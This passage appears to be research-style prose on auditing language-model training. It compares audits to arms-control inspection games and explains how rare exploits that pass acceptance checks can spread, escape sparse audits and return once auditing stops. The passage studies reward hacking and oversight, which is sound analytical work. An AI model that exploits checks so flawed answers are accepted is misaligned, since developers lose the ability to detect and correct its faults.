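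The analogy with a rational player fails in several ways. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) treats any violation as strategic. A strategic player can respond to an announced audit rate before the first audit, but in the filtering model an announcement has no effect, and neither do audits whose results never reach the training data. A language model may respond to a warning in its prompt, but the payoffs in the inspection game don't predict how.

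Audits also have to catch exploits before training can penalise them. If one accepted answer in 10,000 is an exploit and developers audit 10%, they catch one exploit per 100,000 accepted answers on average. That may be too few to change the generator's behaviour, even if the same audit rate would deter a player who understood it. A model penalised for one exploit may also keep using others that the audits haven't yet caught, whereas a player can stop cheating altogether.

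Developers can also limit exploits by changing the training. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that if each round pulls the generator back towards a fixed original distribution, the probability of any answer stays within a constant factor of its original value. This limits how common a rare exploit can become but doesn't eliminate it, and it also limits how common rare right answers can become.

The temptation to stop auditing also arises in training, but with a delay. Once exploits are rare, audits seldom find anything and look like a waste. If developers then stop auditing, exploits start to spread again, and they can't detect this from the acceptance rate.
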